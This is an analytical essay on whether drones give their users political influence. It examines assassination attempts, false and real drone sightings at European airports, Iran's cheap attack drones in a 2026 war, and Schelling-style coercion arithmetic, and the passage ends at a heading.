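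The allegation had small political effects even though no drone had left the ground. Members of the Belgian parliament questioned De Wever himself about it, according to a committee record of La Chambre, the lower house. In the Netherlands, Michon-Derkzen (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Michon-Derkzen (VVD)*, asked the justice minister whether such attacks strike at the foundations of democracy and the rule of law. Maxime Prévot, the Belgian foreign minister, wrote on the day of the announcement that Belgium was stepping up its work against the malicious use of drones. He described an effort already under way, so the plot may have added little to it.

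### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Western and Israeli intelligence services regarded the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons programme. He was shot dead on a road east of Tehran on 27 November 2020. Early Iranian reports described a team of gunmen, but officials soon said the weapon was a remotely operated gun.

Ali Fadavi, deputy commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that the gun had used artificial intelligence and picked out Fakhrizadeh's face. *The New York Times*, which published the fullest public account in September 2021, reported that an operator in another country watched through a camera and decided when to fire, and that the software only helped with the aim. Fadavi's version suited the people who had failed to protect Fakhrizadeh, because a highly intelligent weapon would make their failure easier to excuse. The newspaper relied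 largely on unnamed officials, so its version is not certain either.

The two accounts differ almost only on who recognised the victim. Iran blamed Israel, which has never officially acknowledged the killing, and the newspaper attributed it to Israel's foreign intelligence service. A state had decided that this man mattered, learned his movements over months and put agents in place to prepare the attack. The gun would have been useless without that work, however well it could recognise a face.

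The political result was also mixed. On 1 December, four days after the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered a higher level of uranium enrichment and threatened to restrict international inspections. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it. The bill already existed, but the killing sped it up and won it votes. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021, the opposite of what Israel wanted. Israel may still have gained from the loss of Fakhrizadeh's knowledge, but nobody outside Iran can measure that.

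### Comparing hits with misses

Individual cases are a poor guide to the general effects of assassination, because attackers tend to strike in troubled times, when a country may change course anyway. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) therefore compares attacks that killed a leader with attacks that failed. Once someone has fired the gun or set off the bomb, chance largely decides whether the leader dies. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. In 1976, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, and killed bystanders. If luck separates successful attacks from failed ones, the two groups of countries should be alike in other respects on average, and later differences between them result from the leader's death or survival.

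*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), the working paper that preceded the journal article, gives the detailed figures. Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers and collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker actually used the weapon. They left out plots that the authorities uncovered beforehand, and coups, in which the attacker is trying to seize power. By these rules, the attacks in Caracas and Baghdad would count as failed attempts. The Antwerp plot would not count, and neither would the killing of Fakhrizadeh, who did not lead a country.

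Their basic equation is

y = β · SUCCESS + γX + ε

where y is a later outcome, such as a change from autocracy to democracy, and SUCCESS is 1 if the leader died and 0 if the leader survived. X stands for other known features of the case, including the type of weapon, and ε for everything unmeasured. The coefficient β is the average difference in outcome between hits and misses. It measures the effect of a hit only if SUCCESS is unrelated to ε, that is, if nothing unmeasured made both the death and the outcome more likely. Nobody can test this fully, but Jones and Olken checked eight measurable features of the countries and leaders from the year before each attack. Only population differed noticeably between hits and misses, and one difference in eight could easily be chance. All eight together did not predict which attacks would succeed.

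The results depend heavily on the type of government:

- After the killing of an autocrat, a move to democracy by the following year was 13 percentage points more likely than after a failed attempt. The share of later changes of leader that followed lawful procedures was 19 points higher.
- Ten years on, the countries that had lost an autocrat were still 19 points more likely to be democracies. After 20 years most of that difference had gone.
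- After the killing of a democratic leader, neither measure changed.

Jones and Olken's explanation is that an autocrat can personally alter institutions, while legislatures, courts and elections limit what a democratic leader can do. The effects on war were mixed. Small conflicts already in progress were more likely to intensify if the leader died. The evidence that large wars ended sooner was weaker, and there was no sign that the outcome of an attempt affected whether new wars began.

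### Why the average attempt changes so little

The 13-point difference between successful and failed attempts could arise in two ways. An autocrat's death might make a move to democracy more likely, or an autocrat who survives might crack down and make it less likely. Venezuela after August 2018 looks a good deal like the second case. To separate the two effects, Jones and Olken compared years with attempts to years without them in similar countries. They warn that this comparison is more speculative, because attempts do not happen at random. It suggested that the deaths account for most of the difference, but that failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of a move to democracy.

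Failures are also about three times as common as successes. Let s be the change in the chance of democracy after a killing, and f the change after a failure. With one attempt in four succeeding, the average effect of an attempt is

0.25s + 0.75f

Suppose that s is +9.75 points and f is −3.25, invented numbers chosen to differ by the 13 points in the study. The average is then exactly zero. Jones and Olken similarly conclude from their real estimates that an attempt makes a country's institutions less stable but on average moves them only modestly, if at all, in a particular direction. An attacker who wants democracy is gambling, and the more likely result, a failed attempt, makes matters slightly worse.

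The study's data end in 2004, before any of the cases above, and its averages over 130 years may not apply to governments with modern surveillance and security. It also measures institutions and war but not ordinary policy, so it would miss cases where an assassination changes a democracy's decisions about a treaty or a budget but leaves its institutions intact.

### Killing a leader and steering a government

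To steer a government, an actor has to get it to make a particular decision. Assassination removes one decision-maker and leaves the decisions to a successor, whom the attacker usually cannot choose. Even after the United States captured Maduro, with far greater means than two drones, his own vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

Assassination works better for blocking a policy than for getting a government to adopt one, which requires much more. The man who murdered Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's prime minister, in November 1995 wanted to stop the peace process with the Palestinians. Rabin's successor, Shimon Peres, supported the process but narrowly lost the next election to Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed it. Historians still disagree about how much the murder contributed to the collapse of the process. If it did matter, one killing in a democracy had a large political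 effect of the kind the killer intended, and Jones and Olken's measures would not capture it. This is probably the best case for taking assassination seriously as political influence, though only as a way to block a policy.

Threatening a leader could in principle influence a government more than killing one, because a frightened leader can comply with a demand. But no public demand accompanied any of the four cases above. The drone flight with the clearest message was harmless. It disrupted a public appearance by Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, in September 2013, and seems to have been a publicity stunt by a rival party, according to the head of a counter-drone company quoted by WOLA.

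Better software might let a drone find a president in a crowd and kill more reliably, but it would not help the attacker choose the successor or make a threat believable. Selective killing on a large scale, the subject of the film *Slaughterbots*, might intimidate in a way that a single death does not, though people would still have to tell the survivors what to do.

### Who performed the seven functions

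| Function | Caracas | Baghdad | Antwerp, as alleged | Fakhrizadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and keep operating | Drones, under human control by the government's account | Drones; their degree of autonomy is not public | Nobody, since no drone flew | Agents put the gun in place |
| Recognise objects or people | Attackers, if they were piloting | Little needed, since a residence does not move | Not reached | An operator, or software in Fadavi's version |
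| Choose an act that matters politically | Attackers chose a televised parade | Attackers chose the prime minister's home during an election dispute | Suspects chose politicians | A state chose the scientist |
| Obtain machines, money and access | Attackers | Attackers | Suspects, who had not finished | A state |
| Coordinate them | Attackers | Attackers | Suspects | A state |
| Persuade or state a demand | Nobody; one account boasted of the attack | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in public |
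| Adapt and hold on to gains | The target, through arrests and trials | Parties, through parliament | Nobody; police intervened first | Iran's parliament, against the attacker's aims |

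## Drone flights over European airports and borders, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, managers closed airports in Britain, Denmark, Germany and Belgium after reports of drones, because they could not risk a collision. Governments responded with bans, purchases and new police powers. Investigators never established that there had been a drone at Gatwick or Copenhagen, two of the best-known closures. But Russian drones certainly entered Poland in 2025, and in August 2026 a worker at Leipzig/Halle airport found a drone carrying explosives.

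### Gatwick, December 2018

On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer at Gatwick, south of London, reported two drones, and managers closed the runway. New sightings came in whenever they were about to reopen it, so it stayed shut for about 33 hours. It closed again briefly on the afternoon of 21 December. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers.

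Police arrested a couple who lived nearby, released them without charge two days later and eventually paid them compensation. In April 2019 the police suggested that someone working at the airport might have been responsible, but they never identified an operator. According to Hackaday's *Drones At Danish Airports, A Plea For Responsible Official Response* (2025), freedom of information requests by British drone users led officials to admit that they had no tangible evidence of a drone. Hackaday is an electronics hobbyist site sympathetic to drone users, but nobody has produced a convincing photograph or any wreckage. The evidence for a drone consists of witness reports, some of them from police officers and airport staff.

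In March 2019 the government widened the no-fly zone for drones around airports from 1 km to 5 km. Ministers had been consulting on stricter rules since the previous summer, so the closure probably sped up and strengthened a change that was already coming. That is still a political effect, and it did not require anyone to find the drone.

### The Russian drones over Poland

More than 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during a large attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe on alert as drone and airspace violations surge across the continent* (2025). Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down. *A Three Body Problem*, a Deep Cuts brief on the politics of air incursions, notes that this was the first time NATO had destroyed Russian drones over a member state. Many of the drones were cheap decoys that carry no warhead and fly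 to fixed coordinates. Russia uses them to wear out Ukrainian air defences.

On 10 September Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which any member can invoke when it believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border, with the first extra aircraft coming from Denmark, France and Germany.

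Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said on 10 September that Europe must "build a drone wall", DW reports. The wall would be a network for detecting and stopping drones along the EU's eastern border, as part of a project called Eastern Flank Watch. Earlier that year, the Commission had turned down a request from Estonia and Lithuania to fund a drone wall. In October it proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative covering the whole EU, to be fully working by the end of 2027.

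It is less certain whether Russia meant the drones to enter Poland. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, insisted that it did, while President Trump said it could have been a mistake. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. So many crossed that an accident is hard to believe, though some of the roughly 400 drones Russia launched at Ukraine that night would have strayed anyway.

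Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts nine incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania during 2025 and at least 15 more by 21 May 2026. On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time. The next day Lithuania issued its first red-level air alert and told people in its capital to take shelter. The count includes drones that people found on beaches and in nature reserves, and it does not show who launched each one or why.

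### Copenhagen, Munich and the alarm that followed

On 22 September 2025, twelve days after the Polish incursion, Copenhagen airport closed for several hours because of objects in its airspace. Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe* (2025) reports that 20,000 passengers were affected. Burke and Silk's *Denmark PM* (2025) reports that Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the incident the most serious attack so far on the country's critical infrastructure. Police blamed "a capable operator" with the will and the tools to show off, according to Dawn's *Copenhagen, Oslo airports reopen after drone sightings*.

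Other Danish airports and military bases then reported drones as Denmark prepared to host a summit of EU leaders. The government banned all civilian drone flights from 29 September to 3 October (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). Sweden and Germany sent radar and anti-drone systems.

Munich airport stopped flights on the evenings of 2 and 3 October 2025. In the first closure, 17 departures were cancelled and nearly 3,000 passengers were stranded. The second affected about 6,500 passengers. By October the German government had counted 172 drone-related disruptions to air traffic that year, according to The Washington Times (2025). The government drafted a law giving police explicit authority to shoot down threatening drones, and set up a federal drone defence centre.

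In November, concern about drones spread west to Belgium. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* describes sightings near Kleine-Brogel, an air base that probably holds American nuclear weapons, and temporary closures at the two main airports around Brussels. Belgium installed new detection systems, and the Netherlands planned to spend up to €2.5 billion on defences against drones.

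### How many of the sightings were drones?

The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and Dronewatch, a platform that collects and checks drone reports, reviewed about 60 sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) gives the results:

- Four were confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova.
- Three were drones flown by hobbyists or tourists.
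- Eleven were not drones. The objects people had mistaken for them included aircraft, ships and stars.
- Forty could not be verified, because there was no picture, radar record or debris to check.

The review confirmed Russian drones in three countries, all of which border Ukraine, and none at a western European airport. But its standard of proof is easier to meet when a drone crashes or is shot down. A drone that flies home leaves no debris, and the 40 unverified reports may include some drones that did so. The reports therefore cannot be counted as false alarms, though some newspapers and officials have been just as wrong to count them as attacks.

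Witnesses easily make such mistakes at night, when they cannot judge a light's size or distance. Mick West, who investigates reports of unidentified objects, says a "large stationary drone" usually turns out to be a bright star and a "drone network" to be planes or satellites, according to DroneXL's *Denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025). DroneDJ (2025) reports that dozens of supposed drones in Vilnius were balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes. Both outlets are trade publications with an interest in protecting the reputation of drones, but the Danish police later reached a similar view of their own evidence.

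Danish police ended their inquiry into the Copenhagen Airport shutdown on 25 June 2026, after nine months. They could neither confirm nor rule out drones, and they had no suspects, according to The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) reports that they were left with witness statements and a few isolated radar echoes that they could not explain. Other Danish police districts had examined the rest of the more than 7,000 reported incidents and confirmed no drones, according to ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). Chief inspector Søren Thomassen admitted that the police had not stated their reservations clearly enough in 2025.

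The Danish armed forces disagree in part. They concluded in June 2026 that drones had flown over military sites several times, citing soldiers' observations and technical information that they have not published in full. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), which summarises the defence command's evaluation of its own response, does not cover other authorities' investigations. Both conclusions can be right because they mostly concern different places.

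### Why a mistaken sighting has the same effect

Airport managers have to act on a report before anyone can check it. Suppose that p is the probability that a drone is really there, L the average loss from letting flights continue if it is, and C the cost of closing. If closing prevents the loss, it is the cheaper choice when

pL > C, or in other words p > C/L

As an invented example, if closing an airport cost €1 million and staying open with a drone nearby carried an expected loss of €20 million, managers should close whenever the probability of a drone is above 5%. If every report were exactly at that threshold, 19 in 20 closures would be false alarms, and the policy would still be correct. In practice managers may close at even lower probabilities, because the public would blame them far more for a crash than for a needless closure.

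L is the only one of these quantities that depends on the machine, and it depends mostly on the drone's weight and where it flies. A toy that has lost its signal can be as dangerous to an engine as a military drone of the same weight. Once a report is convincing enough, the airport closes whether the object is a spy drone, a toy or a star. So it is a mistake to infer from a closure what the object was, let alone what it could do. The Danish police made this mistake publicly when they inferred an operator's skill from an event that may not have involved a drone.

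Governments face a similar choice with less time pressure but more publicity. The Danish ban on civilian drone flights came into force within a week of the first closure. The inquiry took nine months, and by then the summit was over and the foreign equipment had left. Each closure also led more people to watch the sky, which produced more reports and made the threat look larger. In *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'*, Paternoster and Schumann (2025) found a sharp rise in disruptions at European airports, but a count of disruptions includes the effects of this extra attention.

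The new defences may still have been worth the money, even if the sightings that prompted them were false alarms. Danish police admitted that they had lacked the right equipment to detect drones, which was a real weakness regardless of who or what exposed it.

### The explosive drone at Leipzig

Airport workers at Leipzig/Halle found a drone on the ground near the southern runway on the night of 4 to 5 August 2026, close to Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes. CNA's *Germany opens terrorism probe after explosive drone found at air cargo hub* reports that the drone carried explosives and that experts removed the detonator. Flights stopped and several planes diverted, but most operations resumed by morning. One of the diverted planes, reportedly a DHL aircraft, struck an unidentified object in the air and suffered minor damage.

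*Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors took over the investigation the next day because of the case's special importance. They suspected an attempt to cause an explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic. *Drohnenangriff*, by Belousova, Ginzel and colleagues, reports that investigators found DNA on equipment near the airport and that a second drone had apparently flown towards the airport. The drone that the workers found could be steered remotely by radio, so there is no reason to think it selected its target autonomously.

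By early September investigators had identified two suspects. Kosmo's *Drohnen-Anschlag auf Leipzig* describes one as a Russian-born man with a Latvian travel document, who left Germany two days before the attack. Investigators identified the other, a Belarusian citizen with a Russian passport, through DNA already linked to crimes in Lithuania and Finland. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt called them "low-level agents" and linked them to the Russian state. On 6 November police were still looking for a third person and had located a suspected launch site, according to onvista's *Drohnenangriff in Leipzig* (2026). The published reports mention no arrest, and no court has tested the evidence.

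The German government formally blamed Russia, which denied involvement, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Sprengstoff-Drohne* (2026). Germany then ordered the Russian consulate general in Bonn to close, and Russia closed the Goethe Institutes, Germany's cultural centres, in several Russian cities, according to Mynet's *Almanya bu kişinin peşinde! Ukrayna uçaklarının yanında patlayıcı yüklü İHA bulunmuştu*. The bomb never exploded, but it contributed to a diplomatic break, though only after investigators had spent a month working out who might have sent it.

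### The case for a deliberate campaign

Many European politicians regard the flights as pressure from Russia. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that it was unclear who was behind every episode, but that she saw a coordinated effort, probably involving Russia, to "sow division". Frederiksen and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, suggested that Russia could be responsible for the flights over Scandinavia. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in September 2025 that the source was still unclear. Russia has repeatedly denied involvement.

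Russia carries out sabotage in Europe. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch research organisation, confidently attributes at least 151 hostile operations since February 2022 to Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). The organisation also says it is difficult to identify who is behind the drone sightings. Russia's record makes it a reasonable suspect but does not show that it flew any particular drone.

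*Russia UAV campaign over Europe*, a July 2026 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, is the most ambitious attempt to show that the flights were part of a campaign. It considers it "highly likely" that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign between August 2024 and February 2026, and "likely" that drones were launched from ships, including the shadow fleet tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. According to Unmanned Airspace, the study accepts that some reports did not involve Russia, or even a drone, but argues that mistakes, hobbyists and opportunists cannot explain the overall pattern.

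Dronewatch replied that nobody had intercepted a control signal, recovered wreckage or found any other technical evidence linking a specific drone to a specific ship. The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe* summarises its objections. The IISS study covers 144 incidents in 13 countries, and in some of them the suspected ship was more than 100 km away. One cited sighting, at the British air base of Lakenheath, was an American F-15 fighter jet, and another was a Belgian police helicopter. Danish police found no connection between the ships they inspected and the suspected drones. But Dronewatch goes too far in citing Denmark as a country where authorities found no evidence of illegal flights, because the Danish armed forces concluded that drones had flown over their bases.

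The dispute is about whether many weak reports add up to strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 144 reports is 1.1 times as probable if Russia is running a campaign as it is if Russia is not. If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 1.1 to the power of 144, or roughly 900,000, which would settle the dispute. If they all come from the same public alarm, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the ratio stays near 1.1. The overlap between reports therefore matters more than their number. The sightings in 2025 came in waves after heavily publicised incidents, so many were probably not independent.

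Michael Hyldgaard, Denmark's chief of defence, reasoned similarly when he said that he had no proof but that one could deduce the answer by putting everything together. Justice minister Nicolai Wammen added that an adversary in hybrid warfare does not reveal itself. That is true, but it means a lack of evidence can never count against the theory. On the public evidence, Russia probably flew some of the drones over western Europe, particularly over military sites, but there is little basis for blaming it for the airport closures.

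Even a proven campaign would not automatically be coercion, because nobody announced what Denmark or Germany had to do for the flights to stop. Repeated strikes can make a threat clear, as in the 2026 Iran war, but lights over an airport could equally be spying, a test of defences or a hobbyist's stray drone. Although Russia may have wanted to weaken support for Ukraine by frightening Europeans, the visible result was more spending on defence against Russia. Russia may still have gained something, because air-defence equipment that stays in western Europe is not protecting Ukrainian cities. That would be influence if Russia had intended it, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

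### Who performed the seven functions

| Function | Gatwick | Poland | Copenhagen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and keep operating | Unknown; perhaps there was no drone | Drones, after a human launch | Unknown; perhaps there was no drone | A drone with a remote-control link |
| Recognise objects or people | Witnesses, perhaps wrongly | Not needed to fly to coordinates | Witnesses, perhaps wrongly | No public evidence that the drone did |
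| Choose an act that matters politically | Managers, by closing the airport | Russia, if the incursion was deliberate | Managers and police | The attackers |
| Obtain machines, money and access | Unknown | Russia | Unknown | The attackers, with Russian support according to Germany |
| Coordinate them | Unknown | Russia launched them during one attack | Unknown | The attackers, who apparently used two drones |
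| Persuade or state a demand | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Adapt and hold on to gains | Britain, by widening the no-fly zone | NATO and the EU, by building up defences | Denmark, through a ban and new equipment | Germany, through its investigation and the consulate closure |

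## Cheap attack drones in the 2026 Iran war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran launched thousands of cheap one-way attack drones at its neighbours, Israel and American bases. Most of the drones only flew to coordinates that people had entered. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and named its conditions for reopening it, whereas nobody who flew drones near Europe's airports announced what a government had to do to make them stop. By early December the war had led to a ceasefire, a short-lived agreement and a long deadlock, but how much the drones contributed to any of these is disputed.

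### From the first strikes to the December deadlock

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them. It closed the Strait of Hormuz on 2 March, according to National Herald's *Iran’s navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*. The strait, between Iran and Oman, carried about one-fifth of the world's oil and gas before the war. Ynet's *Iran demands US blockade relief for Hormuz deal, considers European mine-clearing* reports that Iran enforced the closure by attacking ships with drones and missiles, which drove up oil prices.

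A ceasefire began in early April, but talks in Pakistan failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. On 17 June the US and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, which Ynet explains the negotiators had kept vague on purpose. The memorandum lifted the blockade and reopened the strait for 60 days without compulsory fees, while Iran and Oman were to work out who would manage the strait permanently.

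Iran attacked a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz on 25 June, according to CBS News' *Iran strikes commercial ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In early July it attacked three more ships in two days, and American forces struck Iran in response, according to CBS News' *U.S. launches strikes against Iran to retaliate for attacks on 3 tankers* (2026). Iran moved to close the strait again on 12 July. Later that month President Trump declined to authorise a 14th consecutive night of strikes, giving talks between Iran and Oman a chance, according to an Axios report cited in Geo News' *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Hormuz strait management* (2026).

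Those talks did not reopen the strait either, and by early August the American blockade was back in force. In September American and Iranian negotiators discussed a phased deal, but neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). By early December the US Navy had turned back 163 commercial vessels, and Gulf News' *Trump says US ‘kicking the hell out of Iran’* reported that neither government showed signs of backing down.

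### What a Shahed decides

Iran's best-known attack drone is the Shahed-136. Hindustan Times' *Iran-US conflict* describes it as a weapon with limited intelligence that follows a pre-programmed path to a fixed target on the ground. People choose the target, route and time, and the software only keeps the aircraft on course, like the coordinate-following drone described at the start. It is less autonomous than the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which apparently picked its own target.

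This method works for refineries and air bases because they don't move. A moving tanker is harder to hit because it will have left any fixed point by the time a drone arrives. Either an operator has to steer the drone, or the drone has to be able to recognise a ship. Reports of the attacks in the strait tend to group drones with missiles, so they are poor evidence of how autonomously the drones operated.

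### Number in place of intelligence

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) took the largest share of the drones aimed at the Gulf states and published running totals. By 4 March, five days into the war, its defence ministry had detected 941 Iranian drones. It said that its forces had intercepted 876 and that 65 had fallen inside the country, according to Dawn's *UAE intercepts 3 ballistic missiles, 121 of 129 incoming drones* (2026). The share that got through was

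65 / 941 = 0.069, or about 7%

A drone that fell inside the country may not have hit its target, so by these figures the rate of successful strikes was at most 7%. The figures come from a government at war, which had reasons to make its defences look good.

If N is the number of drones and p is the chance that each gets through, the expected number that get through is N × p. Better software might raise p, for instance by letting the drone react to what it encounters on the way, while more money raises N. Doubling either one doubles the result, but a state with factories and a stockpile can double N much more easily. Numbers can therefore replace the intelligence that would help a drone reach its target, but not the intelligence needed to choose the target. If someone enters the coordinates of an unimportant building, sending a thousand drones does not correct the mistake.

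The chance of getting through also changes as defenders learn. Aletihad later reported a UAE total of 1,475 drones detected, of which 90 fell inside the country. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 534 drones, of which 25, or just under 5%, got through. At that rate, Iran needed about 50% more drones than before for the same number to get through. By then, all the Iranian attacks on the UAE, including missile attacks, had killed six people, so numbers alone had not made these drones weapons of mass destruction.

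Iran was also able to sustain its drone attacks better than its ballistic missile attacks. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the UAE had counted 812 drones and 186 ballistic missiles by 3 March. Over the following day, the count rose by 129 drones and only three ballistic missiles. Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the April ceasefire, half of them at the UAE, according to the Washington Institute, a research organisation. The institute argues that the drones were meant both to hit targets and to crowd the sky, which kept defenders under strain even when they shot nearly everything down.

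Drones can cause losses indirectly by crowding the airspace. In Kuwait, air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. A single drone that gets through can also do serious harm. A drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers, the deadliest attack on US troops in the war, according to National Herald's *Iran says oil tanker caught fire after hitting mine*.

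### The bill for shooting them down

A Shahed costs about $20,000, and other estimates run to about $50,000. An interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. Suppose that the UAE had fired one Patriot interceptor at each of the 876 drones it shot down. The two sides' bills would then have been:

- attacker: 941 × $20,000 to $50,000 = $19 million to $47 million
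- defender: 876 × $4 million = $3.5 billion

Calculations like this assume that defenders use their most expensive weapon every time, but the UAE's totals do not show which weapon brought down which drone. Air forces can also use guns, helicopters, jamming and cheaper missiles. Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine makes interceptor drones for $1,500 to $4,000 each.

If only 5% of the 876 drones met a Patriot interceptor (an invented share) and the others cost $50,000 each to stop, the defender would pay about $176 million for 44 Patriots and $42 million for everything else, or roughly $220 million in total. That is one-sixteenth of the first estimate, and the Patriots account for most of it. The defender would still pay several times as much as the attacker, so the cheap drone keeps an advantage, though a much smaller one than the usual comparison implies.

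When deciding whether to fire, as when deciding whether to close a runway, the defender should compare the cost of acting with the loss it expects to avoid, not with the price of the drone. A $4 million missile that saves a $200 million fuel depot is worth firing, however little the drone cost.

Supply is a more serious limit than cost, because a rich government can pay for interceptors faster than factories can build them. Breaking Defense (2026) judged after ten weeks that defending Israel had used up a larger fraction of the available American interceptors than Iran had used of its medium-range ballistic missiles. This is evidence of a real shortage, but the comparison concerns ballistic missiles. Showing that drones were the main cause would require figures on what each interceptor was fired at, not just the prices of a $20,000 drone and a $4 million missile.

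### What coercion requires

Damage alone does not produce obedience. *Arms and Influence* (1966), the classic account by the economist Thomas Schelling, distinguishes brute force, which means taking something directly, from coercion, which means using the power to hurt to get someone else to hand it over. Coercion works only through future harm that the victim can avoid. It therefore needs a stated demand, a credible threat of harm if the victim refuses, and a credible promise that the harm will stop if the victim complies.

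The promise is easy to forget, and a little algebra shows why it matters. Let H be the harm of continued attacks and D the cost to the target of meeting the demand. Let t be the probability, in the target's view, that the attacks continue if it refuses, and s the probability that they continue even if it complies. Refusing costs tH on average, and complying costs D + sH. Complying is the cheaper choice when

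D < (t − s)H

If the target thinks the attacks will continue whatever it does, t and s are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of harm makes compliance worthwhile. With invented values of 0.9 for t and 0.1 for s, the target would accept a loss of up to 0.8H to comply. If the coercer then breaks a promise and s rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 0.3H, even though the coercer has as many weapons as before.

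Cheap drones mostly affect H and t. Their effect on t has been debated. An older theory holds that states show resolve by accepting risks or losses, such as putting troops in danger, so a threat to send machines might look half-hearted. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues the opposite in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). A state that loses little by fighting on has less reason to give up, so its threat to continue is easier to believe. She supported this with a survey of 259 foreign military officers, who found accepting such risks and losses less convincing as a signal than the older theory assumes.

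Zegart's argument fits Iran only in part. She was also thinking of drones that deliver precise punishment with near certainty, whereas nine in ten Shaheds fail to arrive. But her point about staying power does apply to Iran. In April, after weeks of bombing, Iran still had thousands of one-way attack drones, according to American intelligence that CNN described and The Soufan Center (2026) summarised.

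### How Iran supplied the demand, the threat and the promise

Iranian officials stated the demand. On 13 September, Geo News' *Iran's seven conditions to open Hormuz Strait revealed* (2026) reported that intermediaries had passed seven conditions to Washington. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists them:

- lift the naval blockade of Iran's ports
- withdraw American forces from the areas around Iran
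- stop making threats
- end the war against Iran and its regional allies
- pay compensation for war damage
- lift American sanctions
- release frozen Iranian assets

Iran threatened to keep the Strait of Hormuz closed. General Amir Hatami, the head of Iran's army, said in November that the strait would close further every day until Washington accepted the conditions, according to Mediafax's *Iranul ordonă înăsprirea blocadei din Strâmtoarea Ormuz și amenință SUA cu atacuri* (2026). The threat was easy to believe because Iran was already closing the strait.

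Some ships still passed through the "closed" strait. Mediafax also reports that a maritime monitoring centre counted 114 passages with American help between 19 and 21 November. National Herald cites reports that drones and missiles hit at least 15 commercial vessels trying to leave with such help in the second half of the month. If ships sailed at the same rate throughout that fortnight, about 570 made the trip, and roughly one in 40 was hit. This crude estimate suggests how a strait can be closed to normal trade while some ships still use it. Few owners will send a tanker and its crew on a voyage that dangerous, so much of the effect, as at the airports, comes from people reasonably deciding not to take the risk.

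Iran also promised to reopen the strait within 48 hours if Washington met the conditions. Anews' *Iran says reopening Hormuz ‘not difficult’ if US accepts Tehran’s conditions* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, to the same effect. The promise was the weakest of the three parts, because Iran had attacked a ship eight days after signing the June memorandum. Iran says the vessels it attacked were using a route near Oman that it had not agreed to, where ships pay nothing. Ynet names this dispute over control as the main reason the memorandum collapsed. Even on Iran's account, an American official in December could not be sure what would count as compliance, or how long a reopening would last.

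Iran also has reasons to keep control of the strait that have little to do with the war. Brian Carter of the Institute for the Study of War wrote in May that sovereignty over the strait was one of Tehran's primary objectives, although Tehran might trade it for large gains elsewhere (quoted in Hilotin, 2026, *Can a peace deal preserve free navigation in the Strait of Hormuz?*). If Iran values this control for its own sake, and not just as a means of coercion, it will have a harder time promising to give it up.

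The demand was also hard to accept. *An agreement on the Strait of Hormuz is taking shape* (Lister, 2026) reports the objection by Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, that letting one state control an international waterway and charge tolls would set a precedent for others. That increases D in the inequality, because the effects would reach well beyond the Gulf. By December D was very large and s was uncertain, and more drones would not have changed either.

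### Did the drones move Washington?

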